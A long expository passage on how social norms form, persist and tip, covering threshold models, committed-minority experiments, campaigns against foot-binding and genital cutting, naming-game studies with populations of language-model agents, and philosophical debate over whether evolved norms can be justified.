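Suppose v is 0.6k for everyone. Then everyone has a threshold of 20% and nobody goes first, although all would be better off if all changed. Now suppose v varies evenly between 0 and 1.2k, so the average is still 0.6k. A sixth of the people care enough about the change to go first. That is enough to move everyone whose v is above 0.67k, which brings the total to 44%. The total then rises to 91%, and then to the whole population.

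Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, tested a threshold model on laboratory societies whose preferences changed gradually. People had to weigh the benefit of abandoning an old norm against the loss from not conforming. In 96% of the societies, the model correctly predicted whether the norm would give way. Many societies kept a norm that had become detrimental because people wanted to avoid the losses of the transition. People were more likely to abandon the norm when measures helped them see that others would also gain from the change.

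When participants could decide how much a person lost by not conforming, they set the loss too high, and detrimental norms persisted. In the example above, doubling k raises everyone's threshold from 20% to 35%. The people who started changes tended to tolerate risk more and like conformity less than the others did. A society with few such people may therefore keep a norm that another society abandons, even if both have the same opinion of it.

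The success rate of 96% depends on the experimenters knowing how preferences were changing, as they did in the laboratory. In Granovetter's crowd, a forecaster who knew 99 of the 100 thresholds could still be wrong about the outcome.

### Committed minorities

If people care only about matching one another, v is 0 and the threshold is a half. According to Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, classical stability analysis suggests that a population changes only when 51% of its members begin to change. Mathematicians and physicists had proposed many lower figures, but nobody had tested them. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) did that in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* by planting a committed minority, whose members have a threshold of 0 for the alternative norm.

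Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change* describes ten groups of 20 people who earned money by agreeing on a linguistic norm, a name for a picture. Centola and colleagues had people meet in pairs, and anyone in a group could meet anyone else. Once a group had agreed on a name, confederates of the experimenters began to insist on a different one. When the confederates made up about 25% of the group or more, they consistently overturned the established name, and smaller minorities failed.

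A committed minority of a quarter can be enough to overturn a norm because people have short memories. Suppose that each ordinary member of a large population uses whichever name most of her last five partners used, and that 15% of the population is committed to a new name. Occasionally an ordinary member hears the new name by chance in at least three of her last five meetings and adopts it for a while. At any time about 6% of ordinary members are using it, which raises the new name's share of what people hear to about 20%, where it stays. But if more than about 16.5% of the population is committed, the temporary converts produce further converts faster than they return to the old name, and the old name dies out. The tipping point is about 24% with a memory of 11 meetings and approaches a half with very long memories.

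The critical size is therefore not fixed at 25%, and Centola and colleagues expected it to vary with the setting. Their participants also had no reason to prefer the old name. A landlord who profits from a norm, or a yellow who gets 7 under it, will need more persuading than a participant who is used to calling a face Mary.

The location and movement of committed members can matter as much as their number. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates agents who copy the majority of what they have recently seen among their neighbours, while committed agents move around by swapping places with a neighbour. In many versions of the model, even a small committed minority eventually spread the new convention to everybody. Movement sped up the change most, and longer memories slowed it down. The new convention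 probably spread so reliably because only it had committed supporters. If a few agents had been just as committed to the old convention, neither could ever have taken over completely.

### Whom to persuade first

Campaigns against harmful practices can rarely reach everyone, so organizers hope that the people they persuade will influence others. In *The Promise and the Peril of Using Social Influence to Reverse Harmful Traditions*, Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020) modelled when this works. They found that ordinary differences between people can severely limit this spillover, even if everyone is inclined to conform, and that it matters a good deal whom a campaign chooses to persuade.

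Campaigns often start with the people most open to change. Suppose that 100 people have thresholds of 10, 11, 12 and so on up to 109, so that nobody starts alone and the last ten never follow. A campaign can persuade 20 people outright, and it picks those with the lowest thresholds, from 10 to 29. The next person will change only after 30 others have, so the campaign ends with 20 converts.

If the campaign instead persuades every fifth person, starting with the one whose threshold is 10, those 20 people are followed by people with thresholds of 11, 12, 13 and 14, among others. The total rises to 28, then 35, and eventually 60. Persuading the 20 most resistant people would convert the whole population, because everyone who would otherwise have held out has already changed.

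Resistant people are the hardest to persuade, and a campaign seldom knows who they are. Efferson and colleagues recommended targeting a representative sample as the more robust choice. A campaign that starts with willing people uses up effort on those who needed only a little encouragement, when that effort might have persuaded people who needed more. Its excellent early results may also mislead the campaigners.

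### When a practice marks a group

Having different social groups in a population becomes an obstacle to overturning a norm when a practice comes to stand for one of the groups. Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022), in *Group Identities Can Undermine Social Tipping after Intervention*, ran an experiment around the 2020 American elections. Participants earned more when they coordinated their choices. Once the participants had established a norm, the experimenters changed the incentives to push them towards a new one. Some groups chose between options with neutral labels, and others between options marked with partisan images that had no effect on the payoffs.

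With neutral labels, groups were slow to form a norm but moved quickly to the new one. With partisan images, they formed a norm quickly but kept disagreeing after the intervention, which left everyone worse off. In the formula, a political attachment makes v negative for people whose side the old option represents. If v falls to −k, the threshold reaches 100%, so that person keeps the old option even when everyone else has left it.

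The images left people without agreement on what to do, so they did not really protect the old norm. The result is closer to the fractious state of the demand game. The experiment also does not show that a population with two parties is bound to resist change, since the same kind of people tipped readily when the options had neutral labels. The difference came from the link between option and party. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr similarly concluded from their models that where a harmful tradition contributes to a group's identity, a campaign may have to break that link before social influence can have any effect.

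### Foot-binding and genital cutting

For about a thousand years, Chinese families bound the feet of young girls, which deformed them permanently. The practice disappeared within a generation or so. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, Gerry Mackie (1996) cites figures for Tinghsien, a rural district south of Beijing, where the rate fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to zero by 1919.

Mackie explained both the persistence and the collapse of foot-binding by treating it as a convention of the marriage market. Men's families expected brides with bound feet, so parents who abandoned the custom on their own endangered their daughters' marriage prospects, whatever they thought of it. Reformers therefore founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons supplied husbands for the unbound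 daughters. Such an association needs enough families to marry among themselves, which may be far fewer than half the population. In the demand game, clustering allowed a rare fair demand to invade in much the same way.

The account fits the speed of the change well, but other things changed in China at the same time. Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates interviewed elderly women and argue that footbinding kept girls at sedentary handwork such as spinning, and that the practice declined as factory cloth made this work unprofitable. If they are right, v rose for many families while the associations were lowering the risk of acting on it, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

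Mackie argued that female genital cutting, the removal or injury of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons, had the same structure and that joint pledges could end it too. In 1997, villages in Senegal that had taken part in a programme run by Tostan began to declare publicly against cutting. Researchers can also test the theory without waiting for a pledge. If families cut their daughters mainly because other families do, then nearly every family in a community should cut or almost none should.

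*Female Genital Cutting Is Not a Social Coordination Norm* (Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, 2015) tested this in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Parents may not report cutting truthfully, so the researchers relied on a local custom of painting a girl's feet with henna when she is cut, usually shortly before she starts school. Cutting rates varied continuously across the communities, with cutting and non-cutting families living side by side. The researchers found no sign of the sharp jump in behaviour or attitudes that a tipping point should produce.

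This is strong evidence against the simple version of Mackie's theory, at least for that part of Sudan. Families there may still influence one another. In the bell curve with the wide spread, everyone responds to what others do, yet the population settles at 90% rather than 0 or 100. Varied thresholds could likewise produce any of the rates in Gezira. Where thresholds vary so much, a pledge by most of a village may leave the rest cutting, so a campaign needs to change what families want as well as what they expect of one another.

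Disagreement within a community can help to overturn a norm. Vogt and colleagues (2016), in *Changing Cultural Attitudes towards Female Genital Cutting*, showed Sudanese audiences films in which an extended family argued about whether to continue cutting. The films improved viewers' attitudes towards uncut girls, and one of them had a relatively lasting effect. Since the characters on both sides were Sudanese, viewers could reject cutting without siding with foreigners. However, the study measured attitudes, and people whose attitudes have changed may still wait for their neighbours to abandon cutting first.

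### Conventions among language models

Large language models can also form learning populations when many copies interact. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, gave 24 copies of a model a naming game like the one Centola's participants played. Two random agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each agent's prompt included its last five rounds, but not the fact that it belonged to a population. With three of the four models tested, the agents shared a single letter by about the 15th round, and the fourth model took longer.

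How agents reacted to failure helped determine which letter they settled on. When Llama 3.1 agents could choose only Q or M, they began with no measurable preference, picking M 50.8% of the time. By their third round they picked M about 56% of the time, and they usually settled on M. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, but an agent that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, because no test of a single agent without a history would reveal it.

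Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, repeated the game with eleven pairs of words from a collection of social stereotypes. Interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference, sometimes created one, and sometimes reversed it. For example, single Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to converge on "gay". Four models had nearly the same initial attitude to "her" and "his", but their populations split two against two on which word to adopt. The words are only labels in this game, so a group that settles on one has not adopted a view about anybody.

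Group size also changed how predictable the outcome was. Small groups could settle on either word, because a few chance matches at the start decided the outcome. Beyond a certain size, which ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000 depending on the model and the words, the same word won whenever the population reached agreement. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), a separate study of opinions in groups of 20 to 500 agents, reports that the pull of the majority stayed the same or grew slightly with group size, while the agents' own leaning towards one opinion tended to weaken. Larger groups were therefore at least as likely to get stuck with an opinion that their members did not lean towards on their own.

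### How easily these populations tip

Flint Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents to populations that already had a convention. The share needed to overturn it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had adopted. In one case, a population abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured the share of committed agents needed to replace one convention with another. Across many pairs of conventions, this share often differed greatly by direction. With one model, 3% could move the population from one word to another, but moving it back took more than 63%. How hard a convention is to overturn therefore depends on the rival. The number of available rivals matters too, because a population that would resist a direct change from A to B may accept C first and then B. Fewer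 than a tenth of the routes through one intermediate word needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct route, though some made possible a change that no direct attempt could achieve. The paper also mentions recent work on a human population in which an intermediate practice eased the first step away from an established norm but risked becoming entrenched itself.

In all these experiments any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed 10,000 agents on networks instead. To make this practical, they used tables of how likely each model was to pick each word after each possible history, rather than running the models live. On a network where a few agents had very many connections, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% if they occupied those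 hubs, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they occupied the least connected places.

The network occasionally affected which word became the norm. GPT-4o populations settled on "she" when every agent could meet every other, but mostly on "he" when each agent had only four neighbours. For most models, agents on networks were also easier to tip into a new norm than agents in a fully mixed population, although one Llama result showed the opposite. So agents that are identical except for their position can still differ enormously in their influence on a norm.

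These findings apply to people only if the agents behave like people, and so far they mostly don't. In a single-author preprint, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve small models that anyone can download. Ten formed naming conventions, and he could estimate a tipping point for seven. None of these tipping points fell in the 21–25% range that he takes from the experiment by Centola and colleagues. Two models tipped at 20%, just below that range, but the other five needed at least 30%.

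Six of the models agreed suspiciously fast. For the five whose records survived, each of the first twenty meetings was already a match, always on the first name in the list. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent, those five needed 75 to 129 meetings instead of 50, the earliest point at which his rule could register a convention. They still settled on the same name as before. The agents therefore do some negotiating, but much of the agreement was there from the start. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg, who criticized the earlier experiments, had argued that the models might be reproducing naming games from their training data. Shuffling the lists does not settle that dispute, but it shows how much agreement a shared starting preference can produce by itself.

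### Are many copies a diverse population?

Twenty-four copies of one model differ in what they remember. One has failed with Q and another has succeeded with it, so at a given moment they may choose differently and have different thresholds for switching. This diversity of experience is enough for a population to start in disorder and arrive at a convention.

This diversity disappears once the convention is in place, because every agent's memory then contains the same successful word and the copies have no lasting differences of preference or outlook. There are no risk-tolerant nonconformists like those who began the changes in Andreoni and colleagues' societies. Copies with the same memory have the same chance of trying something new, so whether a norm survives depends almost entirely on one shared pattern of response. That may be why the tipping points range from zero to over 60%, whereas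 human groups playing a similar game tipped at about 25%.

Shared responses also explain why larger groups became more predictable. Among people whose biases differ, some of the biases cancel out as the group grows. Among copies they all point the same way, so a larger group averages out the luck and leaves the bias. Adding copies therefore increases the number of agents without adding much diversity in the sense that matters for overturning a norm. (The same goes for using copies to judge a norm, since they would share one another's blind spots.)

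A population with half its agents from a model that converges on "her" and half from one that converges on "his" could take longer to agree than a population built from one model, or could be easier to tip because some agents would always be inclined to leave the current convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues left such mixtures to future work, and the later studies of group size, networks and indirect tipping also used copies of a single model in each population. Their findings about diversity are therefore limited to differences in agents' memory and position.

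### Tipping towards a worse norm

The formula for a threshold includes what a person gains from the new practice, v, but not whether the practice is morally better. A yellow, for example, gains from a norm that gives her 7. In the experiment by Centola and colleagues, the confederates would have succeeded or failed just the same if the new name had been an insult, as long as the participants didn't mind using it. Flint Ashery and colleagues accordingly describe tipping points both as an opportunity to address global problems and as a risk, particularly if somebody uses them for social control.

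Foot-binding shows that a minority can either spread a norm or end one. On Mackie's account, it began among a small elite around the imperial court and spread as families competed for good marriages, until those who disliked it had to go along. Reformers' associations later ended it with pledges that used the same dependence on what other families did. The reason to praise the pledges has to be that unbound feet are better for girls, since the court elite was also a minority that succeeded.

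The laboratory societies of Andreoni and colleagues tended to move, though late, towards what their members had come to want. Because tipping responded to preferences, it could also establish an unjust norm if people wanted one. If a norm benefits most of a population at the expense of a few, rising support for it lowers the thresholds for adopting it, just as rising support for a fair norm would.

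It also matters how much committed people lose by holding out. Under the norm that gives yellows 7 and greens 3, a green who insists on 5 gives up 3 per meeting until the yellows yield. Under the equity norm, a yellow who insists on 7 gives up 5 per meeting if she gets nothing when a bargain fails, but only 1 if she is rich enough to fall back on 4. A few wealthy yellows could therefore hold out against the equity norm for much longer than poor greens could against the discriminatory one.

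## Explaining a norm and justifying it

If rich yellows hold out until everyone goes back to the norm that gives them 7, a green may ask why she gets only 3. A game theorist can tell her that she would get nothing by asking for more, and that the yellows' savings let them wait longer than she could. This explanation identifies what brought the norm into force and what keeps it there. But she may have wanted a justification, which would give her reasons to comply with the norm or give the population reasons to keep it.

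A reason to comply with a norm may not be a reason to keep it. The green has a good reason to comply, since 3 is better than nothing, and in any equilibrium everyone has a self-interested reason of this kind. But her reason depends on what yellows currently do, and it doesn't bear on whether the population should have this norm instead of equal division. She can therefore consistently ask for 3 every day and campaign to abolish the norm.

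Charles Mills draws the same distinction when he contrasts actual and idealised social contracts. O'Connor uses his contrast to separate Hobbes, Locke, Hume and Rousseau, who wrote mostly about how societies came to have their rules, from followers of John Rawls, who ask what would justify a contract. Mills himself wrote about an actual contract that, on his account, white people made with one another and that excluded everyone else. Such a contract may explain a good deal of colonial history, but it gives the people it excluded no reason to accept its terms.

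### From survival to justification

Few people would claim that a norm is right simply because it exists. A more plausible argument appeals to what the norm has come through:

1. The norm survived competition with alternatives.
2. Competition favours norms with some feature, such as benefit to the group.
3. That feature makes a norm justified.
4. So the norm is justified.

Many long-lived norms have faced little competition. In the simulations by Axtell and colleagues, the fractious state lasted because agents hardly ever tried asking for half, not because it did better than equal division. Ślepowroński writes in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore* that nearly all modern hunter-gatherers live where farming is difficult or impossible, and that their social contract is rigid because experiments would mostly end in starvation. Under Jim Crow, violence deterred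 people from trying anything else. Foot-binding lasted until families could abandon it together. In cases like these, a norm's age may show only that nobody could safely try an alternative.

### Hayek's case for evolved rules

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known defence of the idea that competition selects useful norms. He had argued in 1945 that prices coordinate people who know very little about one another. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without knowing why. As Ślepowroński points out, they can do this without comparing people's welfare or imagining themselves in anyone else's place.

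Hayek thought that rules of conduct, such as those of property and contract, can hold knowledge in a similar way. Suppose a village forbids fishing in a certain bay every spring, and the elders say that the spirits need rest. Fish spawn there then, but nobody in the village knows that this is what the rule is for. Villages without the rule ran out of fish, and their people starved, moved away or copied their neighbours. A reformer who asks why the rule exists hears only about spirits, and if he abolishes it, the village loses the result of many trials that he could never have run. Planners are weakest with rules like this, because the benefits are spread over so many people and years that nobody is well placed to notice them.

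Viktor Vanberg, an economist sympathetic to much of Hayek's work, objected in 1986 that Hayek conflated competition between individuals with competition between groups. Individuals who copy successful behaviour will establish a rule like keeping left, because each driver gains by following it. But each fisherman does best if he enters the bay while the others stay out, so copying success would spread poaching. Competition between villages may favour the ban, but Hayek still needed to explain what stops the poachers within a village. Punishment could stop them, but a village that punishes poaching may also punish whistling, and then both bans will survive. Vanberg concluded that evolved rules can be expected to be beneficial only under suitable conditions, which a follower of Hayek has to specify.

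James Buchanan, another economist, objected that Hayek had taken an argument that works for markets and applied it to laws and institutions. Competition between sellers benefits buyers because rules already forbid theft and fraud. When the rules themselves compete, nothing comparable guides the outcome, and a society may get stuck with bad rules as easily as it may prosper. Buchanan therefore thought people should assess the rules they inherit and change them where they can agree on better ones.

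In the demand game, competition between groups could eliminate the fractious state. But even if it worked perfectly, it would give neither the 7–3 norm nor equal division an advantage over the other, because neither wastes anything. Competition might also favour a norm of raiding one's neighbours.

### Does benefit to the group justify a norm?

Hayek himself denied, in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), that the traditions which survive are necessarily good. He was right to be careful, because even a norm that clearly benefits a group may be hard to justify to some of its members. When greens and yellows move from the fractious state to the 7–3 norm, the yellows get all of the gain. Equal division would produce the same total, so the benefit to the group gives a green no reason to prefer 7–3 over equal division.

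The argument from survival would be more convincing if it relied on a feature that plainly justifies a norm, such as terms that every member could reasonably accept. But competition would then have to favour that feature, and nothing in the learning rules or in rivalry between groups ensures that it does. A norm's survival mostly indicates that the norm is hard to abandon, or perhaps that it is productive, and neither would satisfy the green.

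A norm's survival can still be a reason for caution about changing it. A reformer should hesitate more over a rule if it has competed with real alternatives, if its bad effects would have shown up quickly, and if the people it disadvantaged could have left or objected. The fishing ban meets these conditions fairly well. The right-of-way rule fails badly, because the people best placed to report what was wrong with it risked their lives by doing so.

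### Equal shares and a sense of justice

Skyrms's work on equal division does not rely on the argument from survival. *Models and Reality* (Barrett, Eells et al. 1999), a review of his *Evolution of the Social Contract*, describes his goal as explaining our ethical intuitions without justifying them. The explanation is still ambitious, since Skyrms suggested that the spread of equal demands is perhaps "a beginning of an explanation of the origin of our concept of justice".

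In *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998) have substantial doubts about whether a tendency to ask for half has much to do with a concept of justice. They set these doubts aside because D'Arms had discussed the issue in an earlier paper. They also mention Allan Gibbard's view that evolutionary accounts should try to explain the moral feelings surrounding justice rather than principles about who gets what.

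In *Games Social Animals Play*, Kitcher (1999) illustrates the objection by imagining a greedy newcomer in a population where everyone asks for half. Skyrms's model explains why the newcomer will do badly and disappear, but not why the others would *resent* him for trying to take more than his share, instead of treating him like anyone else whose interests conflict with theirs.

The models with tags strongly support this objection. Yellows who ask one another for 5 may ask greens for 7, and they follow the same learning rule in both cases. If sharing equally with other yellows showed a sense of justice, that sense would have to switch off whenever they met a green. A simpler explanation is that they never had one and only asked for whatever benefited them.

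People may also ask for half for a reason unrelated to ethics. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a player may think the other player is just like her and will do whatever she does, in which case half is the most she can safely ask for. They add that many people would not regard equal division as just if one party needed the resource more or had done more to produce it. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* raises a similar worry about evolutionary models in general. It proposes that individuals who can choose their partners will arrive at proportionate shares, which depend on what else each could be doing.

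In *Reply to critics*, Skyrms (1999) argues that the bargaining game is at least as important for a theory of the social contract as the Prisoner's Dilemma. That is a good answer to someone who thinks the game is a curiosity, but a good model of sharing may not be a model of resentment. In *Robustness and Conceptual Analysis in Evolutionary Game Theory*, Ernst (2005) thinks modellers can also answer the charge that their games are arbitrary and oversimplified, provided they clarify how moral concepts relate to formal games.

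A more recent model comes closer to what Kitcher wanted. Torsell, in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, gives some agents a taste for equality. They value an outcome at

own share − α × (difference between the shares),

where α measures how much they mind inequality, whichever side it favours. The other agents care only about their own share. In the main example, the possible demands are equivalent to 2.5, 5 and 7.5 out of 10. Two agents play 50 rounds together and learn from each other's past demands. Evolution then favours the type that has collected more of the resource, no matter how much its members liked the result.

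With α at 0.25, two selfish agents collect about 228 each, compared with the 250 they would get by sharing equally in every round. Two fair-minded agents, who dislike inequality, collect about 234 each because they settle on a division sooner and waste less. In a mixed pair, the fair-minded agent collects 236 and the selfish one 223. Fair-minded agents do better against both types, so they eventually take over the population. They are slower to give in to a high demand, so when a mixed pair ends up with an unequal split, the fair-minded agent usually gets the larger share.

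A dislike of unequal shares still falls short of resentment, which involves the thought that somebody has wronged you. Torsell's fair-minded agents dislike having too much exactly as strongly as having too little, and they blame nobody for either. Torsell also acknowledges that the result depends on there being only two types of agent and one kind of game. A better model that explained resentment too would show why people believe that taking 7 is unfair, but it would leave open whether they are right.

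### Binmore and fairness as an evolved habit

The game theorist Ken Binmore thinks that evolved fairness norms are all that anyone could justify, and that they can be justified only as ways of getting what people want. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* sets out his account in three steps. First, social conventions that last are equilibria of the repeated "game of life". Second, cultural transmission and competition between groups tend to favour the efficient equilibria. Third, many efficient equilibria remain, and people use fairness norms to choose among them.

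According to Ślepowroński, Binmore holds that when people settle an everyday matter fairly, they implicitly work out what they would agree to if their identities were about to be reassigned at random. This resembles Rawls's original position, in which people choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be. Rawls uses it to find out what is just, whereas Binmore thinks it describes a habit that evolved in families, whose members shared food as insurance against failed hunts. He thinks people later extended this habit to strangers by accident.

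In one of Binmore's examples, Adam and Eve have to choose where to meet. If they fail to meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. Three of their ten options are the most interesting.

| Place | Adam gets | Eve gets | Adam's gain over not meeting | Eve's gain over not meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28 | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| 7 | 34 | 22 | 30 | 20 |
| 8 | 40 | 18 | 36 | 16 |

Place 6 gives Adam and Eve equal gains, place 8 gives the highest total, and place 7 is Nash's bargaining solution, with the highest product of gains. To decide which is fair, they need some way to compare what a unit is worth to each of them. In Binmore's theory, they multiply their gains by weights, called social indices, which come from their culture. If their culture counts Adam's gains at half their size, the weighted gains at place 8 are 18 and 16, closer to equal than at any other place. Place 8 then counts as the egalitarian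 choice, although Adam gains more than twice as much as Eve there before weighting.

The weights matter because they partly reflect who has power. Rawls designed the original position to keep status out of the reasoning. Mozaffar Qizilbash objects that Binmore allows status to influence it again, since people's comparisons may have adapted to existing inequalities. Christoph Schmidt-Petri argues that Binmore's theory permits inequalities that many egalitarians would call morally arbitrary.

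Binmore would not treat this as a refutation. In a passage that Ślepowroński quotes, he admits that he has no absolute source of moral authority, but says nobody else does either. In his view, his hopes for a better society are accidents of his upbringing, and "ought" statements only describe how people can get what they want. So he can dislike the weights that favour Adam and try to change them, but he cannot say that a culture that accepts them is morally mistaken.

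Cyril Hédoin replies that the explanation may weaken the norms Binmore recommends. Someone who learns that past power relations helped shape her sense of fairness may wonder why she should still trust it. Ślepowroński argues that Binmore's practical advice also fails by his own standards. Binmore wants people to use the original position for large social reforms, yet repeatedly warns against generalising from small groups to whole societies. If "ought" is only about means to ends, he also needs to compare fairness with other ways of coordinating, such as prices, laws and hierarchies, but he hardly does so.

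Ślepowroński would limit fairness norms to local matters and protect basic rights and the freedom to leave, so that a community could not entrench something like a caste system. The proposal is sensible, but it relies on rights to protect people from what their neighbours consider fair. Treating those rights as more than another preference goes beyond Binmore's theory.

### Nozick and the history of a distribution

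Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), gave history a direct role in justification. On his view, a distribution is just if people originally acquired their holdings justly and then passed them on by just steps, such as gifts and voluntary exchanges. Neither the resulting pattern nor how long it lasts matters. The advantages that white people gained through violence under Jim Crow are therefore unjust on this theory, and Nozick added that past injustices should be rectified.

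The case of the greens and yellows is harder for him. According to O'Connor, the bargaining models arguably fit his description of a just process, since agents bargain and make their demands freely. Yet an accident of learning can give one group a lasting, unjustified advantage. She also quotes a similar case from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who in 1978 imagined each member of a dominant group deciding, for his own reasons, to trade with a minority only on terms very unfavourable to it. Arrow doubted that the results would be just. Mohseni and colleagues think their bargaining experiment, in which minority members ended up with less, supports the same challenge.

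A defender of Nozick could object that the demand game involves no exchange. The two agents divide a resource that neither owns yet, so the principles of just transfer do not apply. This objection works well for a cake that two strangers find, but less well for an employer and an employee who bargain over what they can produce together.

Nozick could also accept the outcome. He held that other people's choices do not make mine involuntary as long as they had a right to act as they did. If each yellow has a right to refuse a deal, a green who takes 3 because every yellow insists on 7 has still agreed voluntarily. The models cannot prove him wrong, because they show that free steps can disadvantage a group without showing that the disadvantage is unjust. But they make his view harder to accept for anyone who thinks a tag should not decide who gets more.

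### What an explanation can contribute

People who want to replace a norm need to know which alternatives could last. Under Torsell's formula, this can depend on what people care about. A green who gets 3 while a yellow gets 7 values the outcome at 3 − 4α, where α measures how much she cares about equality. If α is above 3/4, she would rather have no deal, and the discriminatory norm is no longer an equilibrium. As long as greens ask for 3, a yellow prefers taking 7 to taking 5 unless her α is above 1. Moral education could therefore end the norm, but only if it made people care about equality a great deal.

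O'Connor doubts that moral education or anti-bias training will achieve much without changes in what people do. Her models suggest that protest and places where disadvantaged people can meet and coordinate may be more effective. They also suggest combining appeals to fairness with redistribution, because unequal power makes unfair norms more likely and more stable. Societies could also weaken social categories by making them easier to change or harder to recognise. Sumptuary laws, which restricted who could wear what, strengthened these categories when they stopped oppressed racial groups from dressing like privileged ones. She doesn't expect a permanent victory over inequity, because the conditions that produce it are present in most societies.

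An explanation can also help to estimate the losses that reform would cause. Suppose that each yellow remembers her last ten meetings with greens, and that all greens begin asking for 5. A yellow keeps demanding 7 until three of those ten meetings have failed, which is just over the 2/7 threshold. By then the greens she has met have lost 9 units between them and she has lost 21. From then on, greens gain 2 per meeting and recover their losses after five meetings, while the yellow gets 2 less per meeting. These figures help greens decide whether a protest is worth it for them. Whether they may impose such losses on yellows depends on whether the yellows had any claim to the extra 2, which cannot be determined from the model.

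Finally, learning where a norm came from can defeat a reason people give for it. If yellows say that greens once agreed to take 3 in return for protection, that defence fails if no such agreement took place. Yellows might say instead that everybody, greens included, finds the split fair, and that so many people are unlikely to be wrong. But if people come to see whatever arrangement they grow up with as just, as Hume and Sugden thought, they would have agreed as widely on a norm that gave greens the 7. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence that either norm is fair. The simulations by Gelpí, Tang and colleagues give another example. Someone could have defended the market's stereotypes by pointing out that agents behaved as predicted, but the newcomers had learned to behave that way because of the market's expectations.

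The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. Concluding that the 7–3 split is unjust because it began with an accident would be an example. Even if driving on the left in Britain also began with an accident, drivers there would still have an excellent reason to keep left. Defeating a particular reason for a norm is different, because there may still be a better one. If the yellows could show that they do most of the baking, they might be entitled to 7, even though their ancestors got it by luck. Debunking arguments are much broader, since they use the origins of moral beliefs to cast doubt on those beliefs in general.

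## The argument that learned norms do not track moral truth

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody once slipped you a pill designed to make you believe it. You can no longer trust the belief, because the pill would have given it to you whether or not it was true, but the discovery doesn't show that the belief is false. Philosophers call such a discovery an undermining defeater, whereas a rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false.

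According to debunking arguments, the origin of moral beliefs is like the pill. A yellow who grew up under a norm that gives yellows 7 and greens 3 may well believe that the split is fair. If her population would have been just as likely to learn that norm whether or not it was fair, she has no more reason to trust her belief than you have to trust the belief about baobabs that the pill gave you.

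### What tracking requires

A learning process is reliable if it often produces the right norm. It is sensitive if it would have produced a different norm in a case where a different one was right. A process can be reliable without being sensitive. If equal division is just, a population that reaches it 95% of the time is reliable. But it may reach equal division only because the payoffs favour it, in which case it would have done so even if a different division had been just.

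Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019) define sensitive and safe beliefs in *Modal Security*. A belief is sensitive if, had it been false, we would not still have held it using the same method. It is safe if, using the same method, we could not easily have had a false belief on that question or a similar enough one.

The words about method are needed for cases like one from Robert Nozick. A grandmother sees that her grandson looks well and concludes that he is. If he had been ill, his parents would have kept him away and told her that he was fine, so she would have believed it anyway. But she judged by looking at him, which is a good method, so what she would have believed on his parents' word is irrelevant. The words about similar questions exclude beliefs that are right by luck. Someone with a bad rule for working out tips may get the right answer for a bill of $9.98, but her belief is not safe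 if the same rule fails on other bills.

Sensitivity is hard to apply to basic moral truths. It is a contingent truth that a particular man is wicked, since he might have lived differently. A basic moral truth connects contingent facts, such as how he lived, to moral conclusions. One example is that it is unfair to give one person more than another when they differ only in a tag. Philosophers who accept basic moral truths usually think they could not have been false, so asking what we would have believed if one *had* been false is asking about an impossible situation. On the standard theory of "if" sentences, any such sentence about an impossible situation is trivially true. Every belief in a necessary truth then counts as sensitive, even one caused by a pill.

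One way around this difficulty is to ask, as someone who does not yet know which norm is just, how likely each norm is to emerge under each hypothesis. The figures in this table are invented.

| If the just norm is | Equity emerges | Yellows 7, greens 3 emerges | Greens 7, yellows 3 emerges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Yellows 7, greens 3 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Greens 7, yellows 3 | 50% | 25% | 25% |

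An observer is 80% confident that equity is just and gives each of the other norms a 10% chance. She then learns that the equity norm is in force. By Bayes' rule, her new confidence that equity is just should be

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.8.

She has learned nothing about justice, and the same would be true if she had found either of the discriminatory norms. Now suppose that the just norm, whichever it is, emerges 60% of the time and each of the others 20%. Finding equity in force would raise her confidence that equity is just from 80% to 92%, and finding the norm that favours yellows would raise her confidence that that norm is just from 10% to 25%. The results of this process are evidence even though it produces an unjust norm 40% of the time. If equity emerged 95% of the time whichever norm was just, she would again learn nothing about justice from finding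 it in force.

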